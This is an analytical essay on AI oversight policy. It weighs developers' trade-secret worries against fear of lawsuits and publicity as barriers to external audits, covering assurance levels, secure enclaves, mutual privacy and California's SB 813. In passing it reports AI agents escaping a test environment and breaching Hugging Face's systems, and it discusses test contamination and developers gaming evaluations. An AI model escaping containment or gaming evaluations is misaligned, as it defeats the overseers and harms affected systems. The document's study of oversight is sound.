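# Is confidentiality the real obstacle to external oversight of AI developers?

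## What outside oversight asks for and what developers keep secret

External oversight of AI developers means that regulators, auditors, evaluators or academic researchers whom a company does not employ examine its models or practices. A handful of firms, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google, build the most capable models and keep much of what they know about them private. Customers can ask a model questions, but they normally cannot see how the company trained it, what its staff found in testing, or who decided that it was fit for release. In a June 2024 open letter, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind complained that the companies had only weak obligations to tell governments what they knew about risks, and none to tell civil society, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share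 risk information*.

Developers commonly answer that anyone who looks closely enough to judge a model will also see things that a rival or a spy would want. The most valuable of these are the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, because whoever copies them can run the model. Developers also guard trade secrets, meaning information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Lawyers use a wider term, confidential business information, for company material that a regulator may hold but not freely publish. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an unresolved dispute in which auditors seek more access and companies resist, citing trade secrets and privacy. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) had already reported that people who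 responded to a US government consultation named lack of access as one of the chief barriers to holding AI companies accountable.

Cryptography and secure hardware now let one party check another's data without seeing it, so they can help if developers resist oversight to protect their secrets. These tools will help less if developers are also worried about lawsuits or launch delays.

### Evaluation, audit and inspection

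An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluator might ask a model for working attack code a thousand times and count the successes. An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard and ends in a conclusion that others can rely on. The auditor may run evaluations, but she also checks whether the company followed its own rules when the results came in. In a regulatory inspection, an official has the legal power to demand material that the company would rather not share, and usually has a duty to keep it confidential in return.

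Much of the outside examination of AI developers is voluntary, even when a government carries it out. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, US officials told technology firms in August 2026 that they would not publish the framework for the government's voluntary reviews of advanced models. The European Union's Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires the largest online platforms to undergo audits with access to source code. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, want AI regulators to follow that precedent. In a newer arrangement, outside assessors known as embedded evaluators work inside the company with access to its internal systems and staff. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on OpenAI's internal tests for deception and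 similar behaviour.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what an audit should involve. By its definition, a frontier AI audit is one in which outsiders with "deep, secure access to non-public information" rigorously check what a developer claims about safety and security, and also judge how well its models and conduct meet the relevant standards. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Several co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so the paper is partly an argument for expanding their own profession. Its most useful contribution is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much trust an audit's conclusion deserves.

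| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What can still escape her | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of one system; some documents; key staff | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of logs; decision records; staff from several departments | Sophisticated fraud; problems in whatever she did not sample | $1 million or more |
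| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and safety-related communications, with authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are rough guesses, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. They placed the best practice of January 2026 at AAL-1 and concede that some other industries would not call work at that level an audit, since the auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible for now.

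### What overseers ask to see, and what a leak would cost

Researchers classify access to the model itself by depth. With black-box access, an evaluator sends queries and reads the outputs, usually through a programming interface (API). Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole model, including its activations (the intermediate values it computes while working on an answer) and the ability to retrain it. External researchers mostly get the shallower forms of access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) states that competition has made companies less open about their data and designs, although some publish parts of their models.

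Tlaie and Farrell distinguish a further arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights. This matters a good deal to the dispute because developers fear losing possession of the weights, and auditors seldom need to possess them in order to compute with them.

A request for access can go well beyond the model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe the leaks that could result from giving outsiders model access and technical information. Brundage and colleagues list organisational records that an auditor may also want. One has to infer from the contents of those records what damage a leak would likely do.

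| What the overseer sees | What a leak would cost the developer | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from an unreleased model | Early news of a product; material for training an imitation | Commercial |
| Versions without safeguards; the safety filters | Methods for getting round the protections | Security |
| Word probabilities, activations, gradients | Clues to size and design; at the extreme, parts of the weights | Commercial, then security |
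| Weights, including checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) | The product itself, which a thief could run without safeguards | Both |
| Training data and source code | Methods that rivals could copy; personal data | Commercial, plus privacy |
| Internal test results and transcripts | Hazardous detail, for example on pathogens; results at odds with public claims | Security, or neither |
| Records of computing power used | The scale and timing of training runs | Commercial |
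| Board minutes, decision logs, incident reports | Business plans; proof that managers ignored a warning | Partly commercial, often neither |
| Staff interviews | Know-how that an assessor could carry to a rival; candid criticism | Partly commercial, often neither |

"Neither" stands for embarrassment and legal exposure. A company may strongly dislike both, but a memo in which an engineer objects to a launch date does not help a competitor or an attacker. Such records are near the bottom of the table, and they are the ones an auditor needs from AAL-2 upwards.

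The upper rows are less clear-cut than they look, because even ordinary API access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used it to recover training data, infer a model's characteristics or train a copy. But paying customers get the same access once the model is on sale, so a leak by an evaluator adds little risk beyond getting the information out earlier.

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much access an auditor needs. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's internals each auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditor was. When the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, across 1,650 small classifiers, more queries and computing power helped more than deeper access. When the task was to catch a developer who passes off the response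 to one input as the response to another, access to the internals was decisive. In detecting lies by four large language models, being able to read even one hidden layer made the crucial difference. For some audits, then, a company could keep its internals closed and offer more queries instead, but this would not work where the auditor suspects cheating. Two of the three experiments used classifiers vastly smaller than any commercial chatbot, so the exact trade-offs will not carry over.

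### Checking without seeing

Privacy-enhancing technologies are methods that let parties compute or prove something about data without showing the data to each other.

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The hardware can also provide signed evidence, called attestation, of which code is running there. A developer could load a model's weights into an enclave and an evaluator could load test questions, with only the scores coming out. Both could use attestation to check that the enclave is running the program they agreed on. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on small systems.

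A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. He hides them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. You then say whether he swapped them. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million, so twenty correct answers should convince him, but he still does not know which ball is which colour.

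Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a result together while each keeps its input private. For example, three colleagues can use it to find their average salary. Each splits her salary into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. Each then announces the sum of the three numbers she holds. Adding these sums gives the total of their salaries, which they divide by three to get the average without anyone disclosing her pay.

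These tools are designed for structured transparency, in which an approved party learns an agreed answer and nothing more. For example, a doorman needs to know that a guest is over eighteen. A card that shows a green light if she is would let him check without seeing her name, address or date of birth.

Charnock and colleagues think the tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for large models. Even if an enclave hides a model's weights, the word probabilities in the model's answers can still reveal its design. The question also has to be agreed beforehand, which is hard to reconcile with the AAL-3 auditor's authority to pursue any suspicion. Older protections exist alongside the cryptography. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive material to financial auditors and prospective buyers, using non-disclosure agreements, monitored laptops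 and closed reading rooms.

### When confidentiality counts as the real obstacle

Confidentiality is the real obstacle to external oversight if removing it alone would produce substantially more oversight. Suppose any outsider could run any test on any model at no cost and with no possibility of a leak. Confidentiality was the real obstacle if the leading developers would then allow outside testing, but not if they would still refuse by citing their release schedules, even if their worries about theft had been sincere. A general move from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is a reasonable measure of "substantially more" oversight. Brundage and colleagues wrote that this step requires investment in both protocols to protect intellectual property and standard methods, which suggests that secrecy is only part of the difficulty.

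The test is demanding when confidentiality and another obstacle are each enough to block an audit. Removing confidentiality alone would then change nothing, so it would fail the test, even though it would still block the audit once the other obstacle was gone.

Oversight can also fail at several points, and secrecy matters more at some than at others. One of these points is access. In a company post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says that embedded assessors receive checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the terms for one assessor, Apollo Research, let OpenAI withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risk or intellectual property, and choose which employees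 the assessors may speak to. Better privacy technology would address the security and intellectual property grounds, but it has no obvious bearing on the choice of interviewees.

An overseer with full access may still be unable to publish what it finds. In October 2026 Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with negotiations who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. Another source told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge the risk. Where it does, secure computation only delays the dispute until someone drafts the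 report. Evaluators can reduce the problem by telling readers whether the redactions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on models inside four developers, includes a statement that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Finally, a published finding may lead to nothing. In May 2026 the US government was considering an early review of new models that would not necessarily have stopped a release. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that review without consequence is not meaningful oversight. The law may also not require a report after an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues note that California's SB 53 did not require a report of the breach because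 of its narrow definition of a "critical safety incident". That definition centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and an enclave would not have changed it.

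## The view that secrecy is the main obstacle

Some advocates of external oversight accept developers' own explanation for why there is so little of it. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) attribute companies' reluctance to "legitimate concerns" about their users' data, the security of their systems and the value of their intellectual property. If they are right, developers would allow outside scrutiny once these concerns were met. The risks are real, but several people who hold this view have a stake in the tools meant to address them. Beers and Toner describe OpenMined's technology, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges early funding from their research centre, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

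### What a thief would gain

Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 and now leads CSET, calls models the companies' "crown jewels" in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). The weights of a leading model probably take up several terabytes, which is awkward but possible to steal. A thief would have the model's abilities without the expert team, the months of research, or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it.

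*The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, estimates that the largest training runs cost close to $1 billion. If a developer believes that each outside team it admits has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a model worth that much, its expected loss is $1 million per team, about what Brundage and colleagues think a moderate-assurance audit costs. The commentary also points out that a state hoping to catch up with the leaders would want their unreleased models, since the public ones are months behind. The unreleased models are also the ones that evaluators most need to test.

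Training methods are valuable too, and much easier to steal. Toner says that such a secret often amounts to a few sentences, or even one, which a spy could copy from an internal document or chat. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information of this kind. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that estimate, a company that learned methods eight months ahead of its own could build a comparable model for about half the computing cost.

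Toner notes that researchers also routinely take methods with them when they change employers. Charnock and colleagues worry that an evaluator who serves several developers could do the same without meaning to. Even if she intends to keep what she saw at one company confidential, she cannot forget it when she advises the next.

Financial auditing offers some evidence that businesses take the risk of leaks seriously. Kang, Lennox and Pandey found in *Client Concerns About Information Spillovers from Sharing Audit Partners* that competitors were less likely to share an audit partner, the senior accountant who leads the work, when they thought a leak would do them more harm. The concern did not stop them from using the same office of the same accounting firm, so having a different partner there was enough to settle it.

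The thefts and leaks on record mostly came through routes other than external oversight. Linwei Ding, whom a US court convicted in January 2026, took confidential files about Google's AI chips while he worked at the company. In April 2026 hackers seized four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading developers. Anthropic reported that three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 accounts to send over 16 million queries to its models in order to train their own. The closest case to a leak by an inspector was in July 2025, when, according to AI Frontiers, a US government staffer accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. The lack of a case involving an evaluator is only weak reassurance, because few evaluators have had enough access to leak anything important.

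### Why evaluators need secrets of their own

Bucknall and colleagues argue that most discussion of the problem covers only half of it, because evaluators also have information they want to keep private. They define P(M) as the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and R(E) as the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. If these sets overlap (P(M) ∩ R(E) ≠ ∅), there is a privacy problem. The problem is mutual if the information that the evaluator wants to keep private, P(E), also overlaps with the information that the owner requires from the evaluator, R(M). "Information" here includes access to models and datasets, as well as assurances, for example that the model under test is the one that customers will use.

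Much of what outside evaluators need is also what developers have reason to keep confidential. Next-word probabilities let evaluators measure a model's performance precisely with fewer repeated runs, but they can also reveal the model's design. Evaluators want a version without safeguards to find the upper limit of what the model can do, and criminals would want the same version. Evaluators may also need the training data to interpret a result. For example, researchers were impressed when GPT-4 drew a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams. The drawing is less impressive if the training data contained many TikZ drawings of animals, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

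Evaluators also need to keep their questions secret, because a model that has trained on them can score well without having the ability they were meant to measure. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks may also be dangerous in themselves.

An outside evaluator may also need to hide her methods from the developer. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that some Volkswagen cars carried software that detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI developer would not need to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

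They concede that the developer does not directly need to read the questions. It needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and keeping her systems secure, and the obvious way to get this is to watch everything she does. The second overlap is therefore easier to remove than the first, because it would disappear if the developer could get the same assurance without watching.

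At present, either the developer must risk handing over its model or the evaluator must risk sending test questions to the developer's servers, and in practice the evaluator nearly always takes the risk. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark. Some developers promise certain customers not to retain their queries, but Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether evaluators get this promise or could verify it. The makers of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, responded by keeping their fully private questions away from commercial models and writing a separate "semi-private" set for those models.

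Bucknall and colleagues trace this imbalance to bargaining power. Evaluations are voluntary, so a developer who dislikes the terms can refuse. They add that a badly drafted legal duty could shift power to the evaluator and put the model's weights at risk. Researchers had also neglected the evaluator's need for confidentiality. For example, earlier proposals for audits using zero-knowledge proofs hid the model but assumed that its owner could see the whole audit.

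Bucknall and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the public should be able to see how evaluators work, because otherwise nobody will catch a bad test. They find this compelling, but think that an accreditation body could vet evaluators instead, or that tests could be more open where the subject is less sensitive. The second is that a developer can help an evaluator if it knows the evaluator's methods. After an audit by the organisation now called METR, Anthropic said that its staff could have helped the auditors find worrying behaviour if they had known more about the methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could give evaluators more access to the model and more information about it, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering what its staff already know. That would preserve the evaluators' independence, but the developer would have to disclose more,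 which makes the first overlap bigger.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that evaluation needs mutual privacy to work well. Secrecy could be a real defect in today's evaluations without being the main reason developers limit them. Some of the motives for secrecy that the paper lists have little to do with thieves or rivals. A developer may hide its training data to defend itself against copyright claims, or be vague about model versions so that it can submit a well-behaved one for testing and sell another. Better protection for trade secrets would not make either developer more forthcoming.

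### Asking for an answer instead of a copy

More oversight may not require anyone to give up privacy, even if both sides have secrets. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) argue in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* that the barriers are "less fundamental than they often appear". Much of the conflict between oversight and privacy arises because people hand over a whole dataset when the recipient only wanted one fact from it.

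They describe three problems. The copy problem is that once you share information, you can no longer control what the recipient does with it. The bundling problem is that the information the recipient needs usually comes with information they don't need, as when security footage that places a suspect at a station also shows everyone else who was there. The recursive oversight problem arises if you ask a trusted third party to look through everything and report back, because someone must then oversee that even better-informed party. A bomb-sniffing dog avoids all three problems because it can indicate that a suitcase is safe without revealing what is inside. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) adds an edit problem, which is that whoever holds the information may alter it before sending it, and the recipient cannot tell.

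All four difficulties arise in testing an AI model. An evaluator may want a single number, such as how often a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen. If she runs the weights on her own computers, the developer loses control of a copy, and she also learns how the model is built. The developer could alter the result if it ran the test for her. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who sees both the model and the questions, but both sides would then have to trust the intermediary.

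Secure computation offers a way to get the number alone. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues break the task into five requirements, which are easier to follow with this example in mind:

- Neither side can see what the other puts in (input privacy).
- Nobody can work backwards from the score to the weights or the questions (output privacy).
- The evaluator can confirm that she is testing the right model (input verification).
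- Both can confirm that the agreed test produced the score (output verification).
- Neither can change the rules without the other's consent (flow governance).

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building such guarantees into the processors that run AI models, so that each party would learn only the final result.

This is the most persuasive part of the case for the secrecy view, because it turns a vague conflict between openness and security into specific engineering problems. But as Trask, Bluemke and colleagues acknowledge, the tools enforce whatever flow of information the parties choose, so someone still has to decide which questions the evaluator may ask. Beers and Toner report that in OpenMined's deployments up to early 2025, the owner of the system could veto any question. The tools also cannot take back an answer once the evaluator has it. Structured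 transparency therefore works best when the developer does not mind what the answer is.

### Whether contracts and reading rooms are enough

If secrecy is the main obstacle, developers should resist oversight most when it involves their weights and training methods, and they should accept it once they can protect that information. Beers and Toner draw this conclusion, writing that owners can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses". If a developer had good protection and still refused oversight, that would count against the view. In a small case that fits the prediction, Google DeepMind (2026) let outsiders test one of its lighter commercial models with questions that the company could not see.

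Toner has since argued that the conflict is smaller than developers make out. In May 2025 she told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on trade secrets in AI that the country has a vital interest both in protecting its companies' secrets and in monitoring what they build. In the written version, which CSET published, she said that the government could pursue both in parallel. She mainly wanted to protect weights, training methods, datasets and hardware designs. These barely overlap with the information she wanted companies to share, which included test results, the goals they train models to pursue, their safety practices and how much they use AI in their own work.

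John Villasenor, another witness, was less sure. He agreed that many transparency rules would touch on trade secrets, and said whether lawmakers could avoid this would probably depend on the sector. Both witnesses may be right, because publishing information is different from checking it. A company can publish a test result without revealing its model's weights, but an auditor who doubts the result may need to run the model herself.

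For cases where the lists do overlap, Toner suggested that auditors work inside the company's own facilities under a non-disclosure agreement. The best objection to the secrecy view is that other industries already protect comparable secrets by ordinary means. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements, reading rooms, escorts, personnel screening and accounts that expire automatically. Mohr, another witness at the House hearing, explained that judges in trade-secret cases can also restrict who sees the material, log their access and make lawyers personally liable for a leak. A developer therefore needs a special reason to claim that safeguards accepted for a rival's lawyers are inadequate for an auditor.

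The usual reply is that a contract can punish a leak but cannot reverse it. Mohr himself noted that a trade secret loses its secrecy, and so its value, once it appears on a public court docket. A developer could sue an evaluator who lost its weights, but a small non-profit could not pay for a billion-dollar model, and no American court could make a foreign intelligence service delete its copy. Contracts are also a poor defence against accidents. Trask, Messing and colleagues warn that test questions could slip into a later training run even when the developer has promised not to log them. Beers and Toner add that secure rooms and long legal agreements are too cumbersome for routine use.

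This reply is strongest when the weights leave the developer's premises. An evaluator with "de facto white-box" access cannot copy the weights, so she adds much less to the risk of theft. Toner makes the related point that the secrets are already at risk, because spies are trying to penetrate the companies that hold them. The evaluator can still leave with what she remembers. An enclave that showed her only scores would prevent that, but it would also keep her from the documents and staff that a full audit requires.

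A reading room does not protect an evaluator's questions, because she has to run them on the developer's machines. Protecting those questions is where the new technology most improves on contracts and physical security. Leaked questions make a test less trustworthy, but developers are the ones who refuse access, and such leaks give them no reason to do so.

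## The view that developers fear lawsuits and bad publicity

An outside audit can hurt a developer even if no secret leaks, because it can show that the company knew its product was dangerous. If the product later injures people, their lawyers will want the auditor's report, and customers and investors may want it much sooner. On this view, developers keep outsiders away mainly to avoid having unwelcome findings on record. Companies rarely admit to this motive, so most of the evidence for it comes from whistleblowers and older industries.

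### How a finding becomes evidence

Suppose an auditor tells a developer that its model can be prompted to write attack code. The company releases it anyway, and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. To win a negligence claim, the hospital must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which depends largely on whether the company could have foreseen the harm. Foreseeability can be hard to prove with AI. In its analysis of a bill on AI defences, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that systems that learn can behave in ways their developers do not foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply rules based on foreseeability and blame. The audit report makes foreseeability much easier to prove, because it shows that the auditor foresaw the harm and told the company.

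The hospital can probably get the report. In US litigation, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery, and a non-disclosure agreement between auditor and developer does not override a court order. A company can usually withhold confidential communications with its own lawyers, but that protection is harder to claim for a report that an independent auditor wrote for others to rely on. An external audit is therefore legally riskier for the developer than the same tests run in-house under a lawyer's direction.

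The audit report can also increase the amount a developer has to pay. Courts may add punitive damages to compensation if a defendant knowingly disregarded a danger. Shareholders may sue as well if the company told them its model was safe while holding an audit that found otherwise.

### When it pays not to know

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. If it does, there is a 20% chance that a court will hold the developer liable, or 70% if the developer had been warned. Without an audit, the developer's expected liability (the average bill over many such cases) is 1% × 20% × $1 billion, or $2 million. If an audit finds the danger and the developer ignores it, expected liability rises to $7 million.

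Now suppose the company can cut the chance of harm to 0.2% by fixing the problem. A court would still treat the company as warned if the harm occurred, so its expected liability is 0.2% × 70% × $1 billion, or $1.4 million. That is only $0.6 million less than if it had never looked. If managers expect the fix to cost more than $0.6 million, the company saves money by avoiding even a free audit, although the fix would prevent $8 million of expected harm.

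The company would behave differently if someone made it look for problems. Once warned, it could reduce its expected liability from $7 million to $1.4 million by fixing the problem, so it would pay up to $5.6 million to do so. A developer facing a $3 million fix would therefore make the repair if it knew about the danger, but it would prefer not to find out.

Encrypting the weights would not change these numbers. The auditor could run every test inside a secure enclave without seeing the model, but the company would still learn of the danger, and that knowledge raises its chance of losing in court. Attestation might even help the victims, because a signed record of which code ran in the enclave would make the result harder to dispute.

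This result depends on the gap between 20% and 70%. Lawyers usually expect liability to encourage testing, because negligence also covers dangers that a careful company would have discovered. If a court were just as likely to punish a developer that never looked, that developer would also expect to pay $7 million, and it would audit whenever it expected the fix to cost less than $5.6 million. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Outsider Oversight* that companies' internal audits tend to focus on the concerns of regulators and customers, mainly to reduce legal risk. So the fear of lawsuits does lead companies to do some testing, but they control it themselves.

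### What Meta's researchers alleged

In September 2025 six current and former Meta employees accused the company of avoiding knowledge in much this way. They filed a disclosure with Congress and two federal regulators, according to *Multiple Company Whistleblowers Expose Meta for Repeatedly Covering Up Dangers to Kids* (2025), a statement from Whistleblower Aid, which represents them. AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reported their claim that lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed research on Meta's virtual-reality products to "establish plausible deniability" about harm to young users.

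According to a letter to Meta from a bipartisan group of senators, published by Senator Blackburn's office (2025), researchers allegedly could not ask teenagers anything that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image. When the legal staff turned down studies, they reportedly cited "regulatory concerns" and the company's reputation, including its wish to avoid actual knowledge that children were using the platform. Such knowledge matters legally because US children's privacy law can apply to a general-audience service once it has actual knowledge that it is collecting data from a child under thirteen. The whistleblowers also said that Meta used attorney-client privilege to conceal research.

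According to techyes' *Meta whistleblowers hearing virtual reality*, two of the researchers testified that Meta's lawyers feared a paper trail that could make the company liable unless it removed a large group of active users. Meta spokesperson Dani Lever replied that the whistleblowers had cherry-picked their examples.

These are allegations about research by a company's own staff on a social product, so they prove nothing about how AI developers treat outside auditors. If they are true, the lawyers were worried about what Meta itself would know, and no protection against copying would have reassured them. Avoiding knowledge can also backfire. The senators called Meta's conduct "willful blindness", and courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they had known it. In the worked example, if a court discovered such a policy, the chance of liability might be much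 closer to 70% than to 20%.

### Whether legal protection leads to more audits

If fear of liability holds audits back, companies should audit more once the law protects them. US states tried such protection for environmental audits. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) describes how firms, most famously the brewer Coors in Colorado, looked for environmental violations at their own plants and then faced significant fines for violations that regulators might never have detected. Several states responded with an audit privilege, which stopped opponents in court from demanding the documents from a regular programme of self-audits or using them as evidence. By 1996 at least six states had added immunity from certain penalties, according to *Environmental Audit Privilege Laws* (1996). The US Environmental Protection Agency opposed these laws, and in 1995 it offered its own incentives to firms that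 found, disclosed and corrected violations.

The protection seems to have made little difference to auditing. Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*, discuss a survey of industrial facilities that found the state laws had no impact on self-auditing or the disclosure of violations. Both worked for the federal agency that opposed the laws, but the survey came from the state legislatures' own association, which had no obvious reason to want that result.

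*Self-Policing in Environmental Regulation* found that air pollution emissions fell under audit privilege and rose under immunity. It did not measure the number of audits, so it cannot show that privilege worked by encouraging audits. The results suggest that hiding a finding from a court affects a company's later behavior differently from forgiving the violation.

This evidence needs care, partly because companies may not have trusted the protection. Adams and Reese's *Scope of Privilege for Environmental Compliance Audits* describes a 2021 case in which a company that was sued under the federal Clean Air Act tried to withhold emissions tests under Texas's audit privilege. The federal court rejected the claim, relying heavily on the Environmental Protection Agency's opposition to such privileges. A state privilege for AI audits could fail in the same way when shareholders sue under federal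 securities law. The survey is therefore better evidence of how companies act under partial protection than of what they would do if their findings were fully protected.

AI developers' own actions also provide some evidence against the liability view. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported an Illinois bill that would require annual outside audits and let the state's attorney general read the reports, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). A company mainly concerned with keeping findings away from lawyers would have had good reason to oppose the bill.

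### Bad publicity and stock listings

A critical report can lose a developer customers on the day it appears, even if the danger it describes never does any harm, whereas a lawsuit over an accident requires a victim. Raji and colleagues give several examples of companies controlling criticism from people they employed or hired. Google, they write, dismissed researchers on its own AI team and blocked them from publishing critiques of large language models, which later became central to its product plans. Facebook reportedly suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. These researchers already had access, so the companies were presumably more worried about their criticism than about what they might see.

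A planned stock listing makes bad news more expensive. A company selling shares to the public must tell buyers about the important risks, and buyers can sue if it misleads them. The company would therefore have to disclose a serious finding made shortly before the sale in its prospectus, which might lower the share price. Suppose that a developer expects a valuation of $500 billion and an audit report lowers it by 1%. The owners lose $5 billion, which is a thousand times the $5 million difference between the warned and unwarned companies in the example above.

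But reputation can also be a reason to audit. If an accident would cost the developer in the example $500 million in lost business, the fix saves a further $4 million on average. The developer then does better to audit as long as it expects the fix to cost less than $4.6 million. A good result may also win customers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) suggested that the trust of businesses, consumers and government buyers could be enough of a reward for passing an independent assessment. A developer that cares about its image should therefore welcome audits it expects to pass, and try to control what happens to the results of the others. That would explain some of the bargaining over publication that Reuters reported, but so would a wish to protect trade secrets.

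### Who pays for protecting the developer

Lawmakers can make findings less dangerous to the company in several ways. An audit privilege keeps the report out of court. A safe harbour protects a company that meets stated conditions, such as fixing what the audit found. A liability shield protects any company whose product has passed, whatever happens afterwards. Lawmakers could also leave the report unprotected and make it equally dangerous for a company not to look for problems. The worked example roughly compares these rules.

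| Rule | Costliest fix the developer would choose to make | Chance that victims win if it ignored a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Victims can use the report in court | $0.6 million | 70% |
| Audit privilege | $1.6 million | 20% |
| Safe harbour for those who fix the problem | $2 million | 70% |
| Liability shield | Only what the auditor insists on | Close to zero |
| Equal liability for failing to look | $5.6 million | 70% |

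Audit privilege removes the reason to avoid an audit, but it also leaves companies under much less pressure to act on the findings. People harmed after a company ignores a warning lose the document that proves their case. Under a safe harbour, they can still use that document against a company that did nothing. But if the protection is complete, as the table assumes, people whom the product injures despite the fix receive no compensation.

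Another kind of safe harbour protects the auditor. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) quotes an outside auditor who said that the biggest barrier to his organisation's work was "probably legal", because collecting data automatically often breaks a website's terms of service and might therefore violate US computer-crime law. In 2020 a federal court refused to treat such breaches as crimes when researchers were collecting data for their studies, but the worry persisted. Protecting these auditors would leave victims no worse off, but it would not give auditors access to anything the developer keeps private.

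Lawmakers in California considered a liability shield in 2025. The March version of SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a product was certified when it caused harm, the company had a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, unless it had committed intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the plan as a predictable framework that would preserve free-market incentives.

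The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that the bill offered "near total immunity". In its example, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The victim's family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The committee also noted that the immunity would give businesses a new reason not to examine the certified models they used, since only intentional misconduct would lose them the protection. And certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards.

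McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, so that a court would assume the developer of a certified product had taken due care unless the victim produced evidence to the contrary. Later amendments removed the presumption too, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

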